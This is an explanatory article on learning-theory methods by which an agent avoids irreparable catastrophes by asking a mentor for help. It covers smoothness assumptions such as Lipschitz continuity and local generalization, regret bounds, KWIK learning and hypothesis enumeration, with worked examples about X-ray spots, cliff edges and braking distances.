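# Similarity and smoothness assumptions that let agents recognize unfamiliar situations

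## The problem: when should a learning agent ask for help?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies agents that act while still learning. At each step the agent observes a state, which is all the information available to it for that choice, and picks an action. Its errors count from the start. Most of the theory concerns how quickly such an agent improves. A smaller body of work concerns errors that later good behavior cannot repair, such as a car crash or a serious surgical mistake. One common approach in that work is to let the agent ask a supervisor for help. A supervisor's time is scarce, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Proofs that a rule is safe depend on assumptions about which new situations are similar enough to old ones for the agent to act alone.

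*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines "catastrophe" as any irreparable harm, such as a wrecked robotic vehicle or a discriminatory prison sentence.

### Trial and error when errors are irreparable

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially work by trying every behavior and keeping what does well. This is sound if the agent can recover from anything it tries. Theorists usually ensure that it can recover by assuming either that the agent is reset to a starting point at regular intervals or that it can get from any state to any other.

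The "Heaven or Hell" problem, from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), shows what happens without such an assumption. An agent starts in a state with two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. The agent can never leave either. Nothing at the start state distinguishes the two actions, so the agent can learn which is which only by taking one, and by then it is too late to use the knowledge. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it gets half of the attainable reward on average, but in any single run it gets either all of it or none.

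*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes two mirror-image environments in which an agent's first output determines all future rewards. Any first output is disastrous in one of the two environments, so no single agent does well in both. More computing power would not help, because the agent has no information about which environment it is in.

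Hutter's own response was to score the agent more leniently. His method counts the fatal choice as one wrong decision and judges every later decision only by what was still possible at that point, so the agent scores well again. He thought this was fairer to an agent that could not have known better. But it is the wrong measure for safety because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, it counts an agent in Hell as successful. All actions there are equally bad, so the agent always takes one of the best available.

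Agents built to satisfy this softer standard can do very badly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to approach the best behavior still open to them in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep testing everything, infinitely often, in case a neglected course of action has become the best one. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. Applied to the event "the agent is destroyed", this means that the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever, and it covers only agents that rule out no computable environment in advance. It doesn't apply to an agent with some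 prior knowledge, but that agent's safety then depends on the knowledge being correct.

### The mentor and the protocol

People seldom learn about dangerous things by trying them; they ask someone. In the theory that someone is the mentor, a supervisor who, when asked, shows the action they would take in the current state. A human doctor overseeing a surgical robot could play this part, as could a backup driver in an autonomous car. Each request is a query. In the version of Plaut and colleagues a single step runs as follows:

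1. The environment produces a state, and the agent observes it.
2. The agent decides whether to query the mentor.
3. If it queries, it sees the mentor's action for this state. If it does not, it sees nothing further.
4. The agent acts, and the next step begins.

The agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem with one query at the start state, if the mentor knows the right action. It never has to try the bad action to learn that it is bad.

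The mentor need not be perfect, because the theory compares the agent with the mentor and not with an ideal. However, an agent that matches a reckless mentor will also be reckless. Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to drop the application if no such mentor exists.

The agent should do nearly as well as the mentor, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help should shrink toward zero as the time horizon T (the number of steps it acts for) grows. Earlier agents were designed with much the same goals. Cohen and his coauthors propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore on its behalf, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

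### Regret, and how small it has to be

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than a reference policy, here the mentor's. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.) Regret equals the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, when both start from the same state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret over 1,000 steps is about 1,000.

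The usual goal in learning theory is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. An agent whose regret is the square root of T loses 100 units of reward over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. Over a million steps, it loses only 0.001 per step. An agent is usually said to have learned if its average loss per step approaches zero in this way.

When errors can be irreparable, an agent cannot guarantee sublinear regret without further help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to T, and notes that possible traps rule out sublinear regret even when the agent knows its environment is one of a finite list. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that a single step with a loss as large as T has the same effect on regret in that run.

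Sublinear regret is also too weak a target when the aim is to avoid catastrophe altogether. Plaut, Zhu and Russell define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of these payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Small risks accumulate in this product but have little effect on the average payoff.

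In this example, the mentor is perfectly safe and three agents each run a small risk at every step. That risk shrinks for all three as T grows, but at different rates.

| Risk at each step | Risks added up over T steps | Chance of catastrophe, T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T (sublinear) | 99.997% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1/(2T) | 1/2 (constant) | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
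| 1/(T√T) | 1/√T (subconstant) | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The agent in the top row does well by the usual standards of learning theory, since its risk per step falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe at every horizon shown. Keeping the summed risk constant is not enough either, because the chance of survival is then (1 − 1/(2T))^T, which approaches about 0.61 as T grows. The danger over the whole run disappears only in the bottom row, where the regret is subconstant, meaning that total regret goes to zero as T grows.

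The sum of risks can be smaller for a longer run because the designer sets the agent's caution according to the run's length, T. An agent that will act for a million steps has to be more careful at each step than one that will act for a hundred. This comparison is between different runs; within a single run, the sum cannot shrink as steps are added.

The agent gets very little feedback to help it meet this target. In the real world, an agent can see whether a catastrophe occurred, but not how probable it was. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has about a 90 percent chance of going well a hundred times in a row, so a clean record is weak evidence that an action is safe. Near misses sometimes carry information about the probability, but they do not reveal it exactly. In the models of Plaut and his coauthors, the agent therefore never sees the payoffs and learns only from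 the mentor's answers. Because the payoffs do not influence what the agent does, a guarantee proved for it holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions.

### Why a mentor is not enough

An agent that queries at every step copies the mentor exactly and has no regret, but it saves no labor. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* lists the practical objections to constant supervision: people don't have enough attention to supervise a growing number of deployed systems, and they may respond too slowly to check each action before the agent takes it. A second AI system could check the actions instead, but it might also err in unfamiliar situations.

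The problem would be minor if the agent could meet only 500 different states. It could ask for help once in each, remember the answers, and never need more than 500 queries. Kosoy's analysis relies on such a finite set of states. Outside such models, an agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice. A car never encounters the same arrangement of traffic, light and rain again, so a table of past answers won't contain its current situation.

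An agent that rarely queries has to infer something about states it never asked about. If it makes 10,000 queries in a million steps, it acts alone on the other 990,000. Plaut gives the example of a robot that is trained to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. The agent can apply past answers to the new case only if the designer supplies an assumption about similarity that connects the two.

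A case like the vase is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it is unlike the data the agent learned from. A change in the kind of data an agent meets is called a distribution shift. Plaut cites a study in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital performed worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He thinks agents will eventually meet such shifts however broad their training, because the world changes after training ends. An agent should therefore recognize OOD states and ask for help, which first requires defining how to measure a state's similarity to the training data.

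### Distance, encoding and Lipschitz continuity

The most direct way to measure how similar two states are is by the distance between them. To make this possible, an encoding represents each state as a list of n numbers. The distance is usually Euclidean, which is the straight-line distance between two points. When n = 1, this is the absolute difference between the two numbers.

Suppose an agent advises on spots found in chest X-rays, and the encoding is a single number, the diameter of the spot in millimeters. (Plaut and his coauthors use such spots as an illustration; the figures here are invented.) A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot lie at distance 0.1. Let f(s) be the probability that no irreparable harm follows if the agent advises waiting when the spot has diameter s. The function f is Lipschitz continuous if some fixed number L, the Lipschitz constant, satisfies

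|f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L × |s − s′|

for every pair of diameters s and s′. In words, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance. On a graph, f may rise and fall, but nowhere more steeply than L.

If L is 0.05 per millimeter and waiting is 99 percent safe at 3 mm, then waiting is at least 98.5 percent safe at 3.1 mm. An agent that knows the mentor chose to wait at 3 mm therefore risks little by waiting at 3.1 mm. At 8 mm, the same calculation guarantees only 74 percent. Waiting may still be safe there, but the agent can't tell from what it learned at 3 mm, so it should ask. Under the smoothness assumption, the agent has more reason to ask the farther it is from states where it has already asked.

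Whether f is smooth depends on the encoding as much as on the medicine. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, two diameters on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their payoffs stay far apart, so no value of L works. Adding a second number to the encoding, 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 10 for larger ones, fixes this. The 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots are then about 10 apart, far enough to allow the jump in payoff. Plaut and colleagues rely on this freedom to choose an encoding when they defend their own smoothness assumption, local generalization, which concerns how much payoff the agent loses by reusing the mentor's action from a nearby state. Even if a suitable encoding exists, the agent still needs some way to tell which states are close under it.

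These guarantees rely on two kinds of assumption. One is smoothness, and the other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, limited set, so that each answer rules out some candidates and may reveal what the mentor would do in very different states. For example, if we know that a driver brakes whenever an obstacle is nearer than some fixed but unknown distance, then seeing the driver brake at 20 meters lets us predict braking at 5. This prediction doesn't depend on how similar the two states are. Plaut and his coauthors use both kinds of assumption together, and being able to ask for help doesn't by itself ensure that either one holds.

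Both assumptions are at least easy to state when the input is a single measured diameter. But a photograph is a list of many thousands of pixel values, and a sentence must first be converted into numbers. Nobody has shown in general that the numbers engineers use for images and text place states of similar danger close together, or that a mentor's judgments about them come from a collection that anyone could write down. On the first point, Plaut leaves open whether the standard methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in effect compute similarity under a suitable distance.

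## Stating the similarity assumption: Lipschitz continuity and local generalization

Lipschitz continuity limits how fast the payoff of one action changes from state to state. An agent with a mentor never sees payoffs, so it needs a slightly different assumption, one that lets it judge what it would lose by repeating what the mentor did in an earlier state. Plaut and colleagues state this assumption separately and call it local generalization. Their proofs depend on it. Without it, an agent that seldom asks the mentor can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor follows a very simple policy.

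### The formula, term by term

Let m(s) be the action that the mentor takes in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at this step if the agent takes action a in state s. Local generalization holds if there is a number L such that, for every two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

The first term, μ(s, m(s)), is the chance that the agent gets through the step safely if it does what the mentor would do in state s. In μ(s, m(s′)), the agent is still in s but takes the action the mentor chose in s′. The difference between the two terms is how much the chance of safety drops when the agent reuses an old answer instead of asking for a new one. On the right, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the encodings of the two states, and L converts that distance into a probability.

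Both terms on the left use the current state s but different actions, whereas Lipschitz continuity compares different states under the same action.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the X-ray agent sees a 4 mm spot. The mentor would order a biopsy, which avoids irreparable harm with probability 0.99, while waiting avoids it with probability 0.96. The nearest earlier case is a 3 mm spot, for which the mentor chose to wait. If the agent copies that choice, the probability of avoiding harm falls by 0.03. The spots differ by 1 mm, so this pair of states is compatible with any L of at least 0.03 per millimeter. The assumption is that a single L holds for every such pair, including pairs that the agent never meets.

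Since μ is a probability, the left side can't exceed 1, so the inequality places no constraint on states farther apart than 1/L. With L = 0.05 per millimeter, an answer at 3 mm guarantees nothing about a spot larger than 23 mm. Because of the absolute value, the inequality prevents the borrowed action from being either much worse or much better than the mentor's own. The first restriction is enough to limit the agent's loss, and the second matters only if the mentor makes mistakes.

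Plaut and colleagues let the payoff function vary from one step to the next, as it might if a hospital changed its equipment, but the same L must work at every step. Because the mentor's policy stays fixed, this requirement also limits how far the payoffs can drift.

In the proofs, local generalization limits the size of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent acts alone only if it has an example of the mentor taking the same action in a situation within distance ε of the current one. If that action is wrong, the agent loses at most Lε in payoff. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent's total regret (with payoffs added up over the run) is at most Lε times a bound on the expected number of wrong actions. Smoothness does not keep that number small, so they also need a limited policy class.

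### From smooth payoffs to local generalization

Lipschitz continuity is the more familiar assumption, and a designer may find it easier to defend. Suppose it holds for the payoff of every action, and write d for the distance between s and s′. If the mentor also picks the safest action in every state, local generalization follows, with 2L in place of L. The proof by Plaut and colleagues takes three steps:

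1. μ(s, m(s′)) ≥ μ(s′, m(s′)) − Ld. The mentor's action from s′ loses at most Ld of its safety when the agent uses it in s instead.
2. μ(s′, m(s′)) ≥ μ(s′, m(s)). In s′ the mentor could have chosen m(s) and did not, so m(s) is no safer there.
3. μ(s′, m(s)) ≥ μ(s, m(s)) − Ld. This is smoothness again, now for the action m(s).

Combining the three lines gives μ(s, m(s′)) ≥ μ(s, m(s)) − 2Ld. The borrowed action m(s′) also can't do better than the mentor's own action m(s), because m(s) is the best action available in s. The two payoffs therefore differ by at most 2Ld.

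The constant doubles because the old answer may get worse between s′ and s while another action gets better. Suppose waiting and operating both have a payoff of 0.95 at 3 mm, and the mentor waits. At 4 mm, the payoff of waiting has fallen to 0.90 and that of operating has risen to 1. Each payoff has changed by only 0.05 over 1 mm, but an agent that still waits loses 0.10. This loss equals the bound, so no constant smaller than 2L works in general.

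Only step 2 uses the mentor's judgment, and it can fail if the mentor is even slightly suboptimal. If the mentor's choice is always within δ of the best, the bound on the loss becomes 2Ld + δ, and the δ remains even as the distance d shrinks to zero. With δ = 0.001, an agent might lose 0.001 by copying an answer from an almost identical state, so there may be no value of L that satisfies the formula. A designer who argues from smooth payoffs therefore also has to argue that the mentor is optimal. Plaut and colleagues allow a suboptimal mentor, so they assume local generalization directly.

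The main text of *Avoiding Catastrophe* states that local generalization implies Lipschitz continuity for an optimal mentor, and cites a proposition in the appendix. But that proposition states the reverse, that Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization, as does their later paper. A small example shows that the proposition is right and the main text is misworded.

### Where the two assumptions come apart

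Local generalization does not imply Lipschitz continuity, even when the mentor is optimal. Suppose a mentor orders a biopsy for every spot, whatever its size, and a biopsy is always perfectly safe. Waiting is also safe for spots up to 3 mm, but is certain to end badly for larger ones, so always ordering a biopsy is optimal. The payoff of waiting drops from 1 to 0 at 3 mm, so it is not Lipschitz continuous for any L. Yet local generalization holds for every L, because m(s) and m(s′) are always the same action, which makes the left side of the formula zero.

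The opposite failure requires a mentor who errs. Suppose a biopsy is always safe and waiting is always fatal, whatever the spot's size. Payoffs then don't depend on the state, so they are as smooth as possible. The mentor orders a biopsy for spots up to 3 mm but mistakenly waits on larger ones. An agent that sees a 2.99 mm spot and copies the mentor's answer for a 3.01 mm spot will wait, which is fatal, when the mentor would have ordered a safe biopsy. The loss stays the same however close the two sizes are on either side of 3 mm, so no constant L can bound it in proportion to the distance between them.

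In both examples, whether local generalization holds depends on the payoffs where the mentor's action changes. The assumption doesn't restrict payoffs within a region where the mentor always takes the same action, but where the mentor switches, it requires the two actions to be about equally safe. An optimal mentor with smooth payoffs meets this requirement automatically, because it switches actions only where their payoffs cross. A designer could check the requirement in practice by finding pairs of similar cases in which the mentor acts differently and asking whether the other action would have been acceptable.

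Without a mentor, there is no earlier answer to copy, so the designer has to rely on the rewards themselves. Plaut describes such an agent, from his work with Liaw, that can either act or abstain. Acting earns a positive reward in a fully familiar state, and Lipschitz continuity prevents rewards from dropping suddenly, so the agent can explore outward from that state with limited losses.

### When the agent also has to earn reward

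Avoiding catastrophe is the only goal in the formula above. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues also want the agent to earn reward in an environment where each action affects the states that follow. They therefore apply local generalization to the next state. If P(s, a) is the probability distribution of the next state after action a in state s, they assume that

‖P(s, m(s)) − P(s, m(s′))‖ ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖,

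where the left side is now the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. If the event is "the car is in the ditch", copying an answer from distance d may change its probability by at most Ld. The same has to be true of every other event, harmful or not.

This condition can fail even when the version for catastrophe holds. Suppose a mentor driving across an open field passes a tree on the left if the car is slightly left of center, and on the right otherwise. Both routes are safe, so copying the wrong one carries no risk. But near the center line, a tiny shift in position changes which side the mentor chooses, and therefore where the car ends up. If the steering is precise, the total variation distance is 1 however close the two starting positions are. The designer would have to encode the two sides of the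 line as far apart, although they are equally safe. In their final theorem, Plaut and colleagues need no corresponding condition on the rewards, but they keep the one on transitions.

### Does a suitable encoding always exist?

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization partly by arguing that transferring knowledge between similar situations seems fundamental to intelligence. They also argue, more technically, that the designer can choose the encoding, so if one encoding violates the assumption, another may satisfy it, as with the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots. The agent doesn't have to know the encoding or the value of L. It only has to compute the distance from the present state to the nearest of certain earlier states, which they argue is more tractable than constructing the full encoding.

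Some encoding always satisfies local generalization, but this fact is too weak to support much. Plaut and colleagues assume that the possible states are countable, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and use the numbers as the encoding. Any two different states are then at least 1 apart, and no loss of probability can exceed 1, so local generalization holds with L = 1 for every mentor and payoff function. But an agent whose familiarity threshold ε is below 1 will recognize only exact repetitions and ask in every new state. Ten thousand different states span at least 9,999 units under this encoding, and the bound on the number of queries grows with that span. Giving each state its own dimension would keep the distances short, but the bound also gets worse as dimensions are added.

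A useful encoding must also be compact, placing many states close together while separating any two where the mentor's answer for one would be dangerous in the other. Compact encodings exist for every problem too, and they can be just as useless. Suppose the mentor can either wait or operate. One encoding maps all the states in which the mentor would wait to different points between 0 and 1, and all the states in which the mentor would operate to points between 2 and 3. Copying an answer within either interval does no harm because the answer is the same throughout, and the distance between the intervals is at least 1. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 1, on a line only 3 units long. However, placing a new X-ray on that line requires knowing what the mentor would do with it, which is what the agent was going to ask.

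The key assumption is that the agent can compute distances under a compact encoding before it knows the answer. The algorithm in the later paper needs the exact distances. Plaut and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation and compare it to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution states, which does not exist.

The X-ray example makes the task look easier than it is, because the designer knows that the risk jumps at 3 mm and can move the encodings of sizes just below and just above that point farther apart. If the designer knew only that the risk jumps somewhere between 2 mm and 8 mm, they would have to stretch the encoding across that whole range.

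### Cliff edges

Payoffs can be continuous and still change too steeply for the assumption to help much. Suppose a robot is rolling toward the edge of a loading dock, and its chance of staying on the dock if it moves forward falls from 1 to 0 over the last centimeter. A drop of 1 over 0.01 m means L is at least 100 per meter. To keep the loss from a reused answer under 0.001, the robot needs an example within 0.001/100 of a meter, or 0.01 mm.

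Each example then covers 0.01 mm on either side, so a 10 m dock takes 500,000 examples. Nearly all of them are unnecessary, because the risk changes only in the last centimeter, which 500 would cover. They are required anyway because L is a single number for the whole state space, set by the place where the risk changes fastest. Stretching only the last centimeter of the encoding would solve the problem, if the designer knows where the edge is.

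Steep payoffs also show how little it helps that the agent need not know L. In one dimension the later paper sets the threshold ε at 1 divided by the square root of T, which is 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps. This is a distance in the units of the encoding, whatever those are. Here is the same dock measured in two ways:

| Unit of the encoding | Threshold of 0.01 means | L per unit | Most that one reused answer can cost | Length of the dock divided by the threshold |
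|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | 1 cm | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Millimeter | 0.01 mm | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

The last column approximates the part of the bound on queries that comes from covering the dock with examples. In meters, the agent asks fairly seldom, but a single reused answer could be fatal. In millimeters, each reused answer is nearly harmless, but the bound doesn't limit queries because it allows a million of them in 10,000 steps. Both problems fade as T grows, because the theorem concerns long runs. Anyone certifying a run of a particular length still needs to know L, even though the agent does not.

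All of this assumes a mentor who keeps moving forward until the last centimeter. Suppose instead that the mentor stops a meter from the edge and that stopping is always safe. An agent at the edge can then copy "forward" only from states at least a meter away. The loss of 1 is spread over that meter, so local generalization holds with L = 1 per meter. With a margin of 10 cm, L would have to be 10 per meter. The payoffs still have a Lipschitz constant of 100, so the improvement comes entirely from the mentor's caution, and a designer who can't find a better encoding may be able to find a more careful mentor.

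Plaut thinks smoothness assumptions are justified in many contexts but probably not all, and leaves the question of when they hold to future work.

### Close calls

A driver who misses another car by a few inches has done no damage, but has learned that the maneuver was dangerous. Plaut would like agents to learn from such close calls. Learning from them seems to require a measure of distance, since the driver came near to a crash. But Plaut expects any Lipschitz-type smoothness condition to struggle here, because the near miss and the crash are very similar situations, yet only the crash is irreparable. He lists the problem among his open projects.

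Part of the difficulty goes away if we separate outcomes from probabilities. Suppose a car plans to pass another with some clearance, and the actual clearance differs from the plan by up to 50 cm either way, with all errors equally likely. With a planned clearance of 10 cm the chance of a crash is 40 percent, and with 11 cm it is 39 percent. The outcome jumps from harmless to irreparable when the actual clearance reaches zero, but the probability of a crash changes by only one percentage point per centimeter of planned clearance. Smoothness is therefore a reasonable assumption here if the state describes the situation when the agent chooses. Without the random error, the probability would jump too, as it does at the cliff edge.

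An agent in these models also can't become more careful after a near miss, because its only information comes from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues note that their model doesn't capture how a person who has had serious food poisoning is more careful about food afterward.

### Smoothness across tasks

So far, the comparisons have been between two states in the same task. Many agents now receive their task as an instruction after training, so the instruction is part of what they observe. Whether they can reuse what they learned depends on how much the right behavior changes between similar tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) asked whether that change is larger when the behavior has to be safe.

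They proved a result for a standard problem in control theory. A system has a state x, a list of numbers, which at each step becomes Ax + Bu + Dw, where u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The agent receives a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step, so it should keep x near zero without acting too strongly. The matrix Q represents the task, since it determines how heavily each deviation is penalized. Control theory gives the best controller for each Q in the form u = Kx, where K is a matrix. The "unsafe" controller minimizes the expected penalty under random disturbances that average zero, while the "safe" one minimizes the penalty under the worst disturbances of a given total size. In both cases K depends on Q, and the Lipschitz constant of the map from Q to K measures how fast the controller can change with the task.

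Under certain conditions on the matrices, Slutzky and his coauthors prove that the constant for the safe controller is at least

α³ / ( ‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) )

times the constant for the unsafe one. The bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well A, B and R line up. This factor can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be smaller than 1. In one dimension with B = R = 1, α is 1 and the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). That is about 17 for A = 0.01 and 1.7 for A = 0.1, but only 0.83 for A = 0.2, where the theorem no longer shows that safety makes the map steeper. In this case the theorem covers only values of A up to about 0.26, meaning systems that quickly come to rest by themselves. The factor is also a ratio. It is largest when A is small, where the unsafe controller hardly varies with the task, so a large factor need not mean that the safe controller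 varies a great deal. In simulations of four-dimensional systems, the estimated constant was consistently higher with safety than without, even when the conditions of the theorem failed.

The experiments trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher on some tasks, then tested them on others. Slutzky and colleagues used the control problem, now with ten dimensions, and a simulated quadcopter that a small neural network had to fly to a given point. The safe teacher either kept out of forbidden regions or withstood the worst possible push within a force limit. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, to do office tasks in customer-management software. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements in the instructions. The figures are average distances between the agent's and teacher's outputs, and are comparable only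 within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem, finite data | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (forbidden regions) | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Safe (pushes) | 0.71 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer-management software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On the training tasks, the agents copied both kinds of teacher fairly well, although the quadcopter's errors were about twice as large with the safe teachers. On new tasks, the error was higher with the safe teacher in every setting, by a factor of about 120 in the control problem, 6 to 8 for the quadcopter and 1.5 for the language model. The effect was weakest for the language model, which is the setting most like a deployed agent, and that test used one small model. The error measures how far the agent departs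 from its teacher and does not count accidents.

This is consistent with local generalization, which allows the mentor's action to change abruptly as long as either action is safe. But it weakens the case for assuming that an answer for one task will work for a similar one, because a safe mentor's behavior may change a great deal between tasks with similar descriptions. Slutzky and his coauthors think more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, and they suggest learning representations of tasks and safety characteristics that make the relation between them simpler. This is the same remedy as re-encoding the X-ray spots, with the same difficulty that someone has to find the representation before knowing what safe behavior looks like in the new task.

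## Limiting the hypotheses: disagreement as a sign of novelty

An agent can also recognize unfamiliar states by keeping a list of hypotheses about what the mentor would do. It deletes each hypothesis that conflicts with one of the mentor's answers, and asks for help whenever the remaining ones disagree about the current state. This requires no measure of distance, so the designer doesn't need an encoding that places similar states close together. However, the list must contain the true hypothesis, and such a list can be as hard to find as a good encoding.

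If the driver always brakes within some fixed but unknown distance, an agent that sees the car brake at 20 meters knows to brake at 5 meters too. At 40 meters, the hypotheses that fit what it has seen disagree, so the agent has to ask. Learning theorists call the set of these remaining hypotheses the version space, and the states on which they disagree the disagreement region.

### Knowing what it knows

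*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a general framework, called KWIK, around this idea. At each step the environment presents a state, and the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". It sees the correct output only after answering "I don't know", so this answer works like a query to a mentor. A run fails if any prediction misses by more than a set tolerance, and the probability of failure must stay below a small number δ. The number of queries must also stay within a limit that holds for every sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary. This suits an agent whose actions influence which states it sees next, because nobody can say in advance how those states will be distributed.

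A route-planning example in the paper shows that such a learner can be certain about cases far from its data and uncertain about cases close to it. The cost of each road segment is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. The learner has traveled a segment with features (1, 1, 1), which cost 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0), which cost 1. Subtracting the second segment from the first gives features (0, 1, 1), so the learner can be certain that a segment with those features costs 2. By the same reasoning, a segment with features (50, 80, 80) must cost 210, although it is far from both examples. But a segment with features (1, 0, 1) could cost anything, although it differs from each example in only one feature.

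If the list of hypotheses H is finite and the answers contain no noise, a very simple method works. Li and colleagues call it the enumeration algorithm:

1. Start with every hypothesis in H.
2. When a state arrives, compute what each surviving hypothesis predicts.
3. If they all predict the same output, use it.
4. If they differ, query, and delete every hypothesis that predicted wrongly.

Each query rules out at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner is never wrong and makes at most |H| − 1 queries, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

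In another of their examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With 10 regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorizes answers might have to ask about each one. But there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 89 queries.

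Some infinite classes are just as manageable. For example, three queries are enough if the output is the distance to an unknown point in the plane. The agent needs many more queries when noise makes the mentor's answers inconsistent. To estimate a single unknown probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the method of Li and his coauthors uses 185 queries, whereas one would be enough if the learner could observe the probability itself.

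### The price of never being wrong

Suppose the driver's braking distance is a whole number of decimeters from 0 to 1,023, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. An agent that is allowed to make mistakes can follow the majority of the remaining hypotheses. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of those hypotheses were wrong too, and it deletes the wrong ones. After 10 mistakes only one hypothesis can be left, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024.

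An agent that must never be wrong can need far more queries. Suppose the car approaches a wall from 1,023 decimeters away, moving 1 decimeter per step. At the first step, only the hypothesis "1,023" predicts braking. The agent has to ask the driver, who does not brake, and this eliminates only that hypothesis. The same happens at 1,022, 1,021 and so on. If the driver brakes only at the last decimeter, the agent makes 1,023 queries, the most the enumeration algorithm can need. An agent that could choose its own test cases would find the braking distance in 10 queries by repeatedly halving the range, but a deployed agent has to deal with the states it meets.

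Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum point out in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that the bound of |H| − 1 is tight for thresholds like these. They asked how many fewer queries a learner needs if it may make a few mistakes. With one mistake allowed, a simple version of their method has the agent query when at least 32 hypotheses (the square root of 1,024) are in the minority, and otherwise follow the majority. Each query then removes at least 32 hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than 32, which the agent can sort out by enumeration. This takes at most 64 queries, and a refinement lowers the number to about 45. With k mistakes allowed, the agent needs at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) queries.

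| Mistakes allowed | Most queries needed for 1,024 thresholds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Whether the agent can risk a mistake depends on how much harm the mistake would do. If the car approaches the wall as before, the majority always predicts driving on until only two hypotheses remain. An agent that follows the majority therefore makes its mistake where the driver first brakes, and it brakes one decimeter later. This is harmless if payoffs change gradually, as they do under local generalization. But suppose exactly one of 1,024 unrelated states is dangerous. An agent that treats every state as safe makes only one mistake, but makes it in the dangerous state. To avoid that mistake, the agent may have to ask about 1,023 states.

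### Weighing hypotheses by probability

The enumeration algorithm takes every surviving hypothesis equally seriously. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates that probability as evidence comes in, so it can drop the least likely ones before the evidence strictly refutes them.

The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a set level. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent lets the mentor decide.

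This check assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, an action that passes the check is one the mentor might take, so it is safe. The remaining hypotheses may still disagree about which action is best. The agent can find out by trying safe actions, and it can end up doing better than the mentor.

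Kosoy measures the length of the task by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose weight. The bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of this length, and the number of queries grows at most in proportion to its fourth root. The regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with 1,024 hypotheses the task must last at least about 10^18 steps before the bound rules anything out, even if the unspecified constant in the theorem is only 1. The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions.

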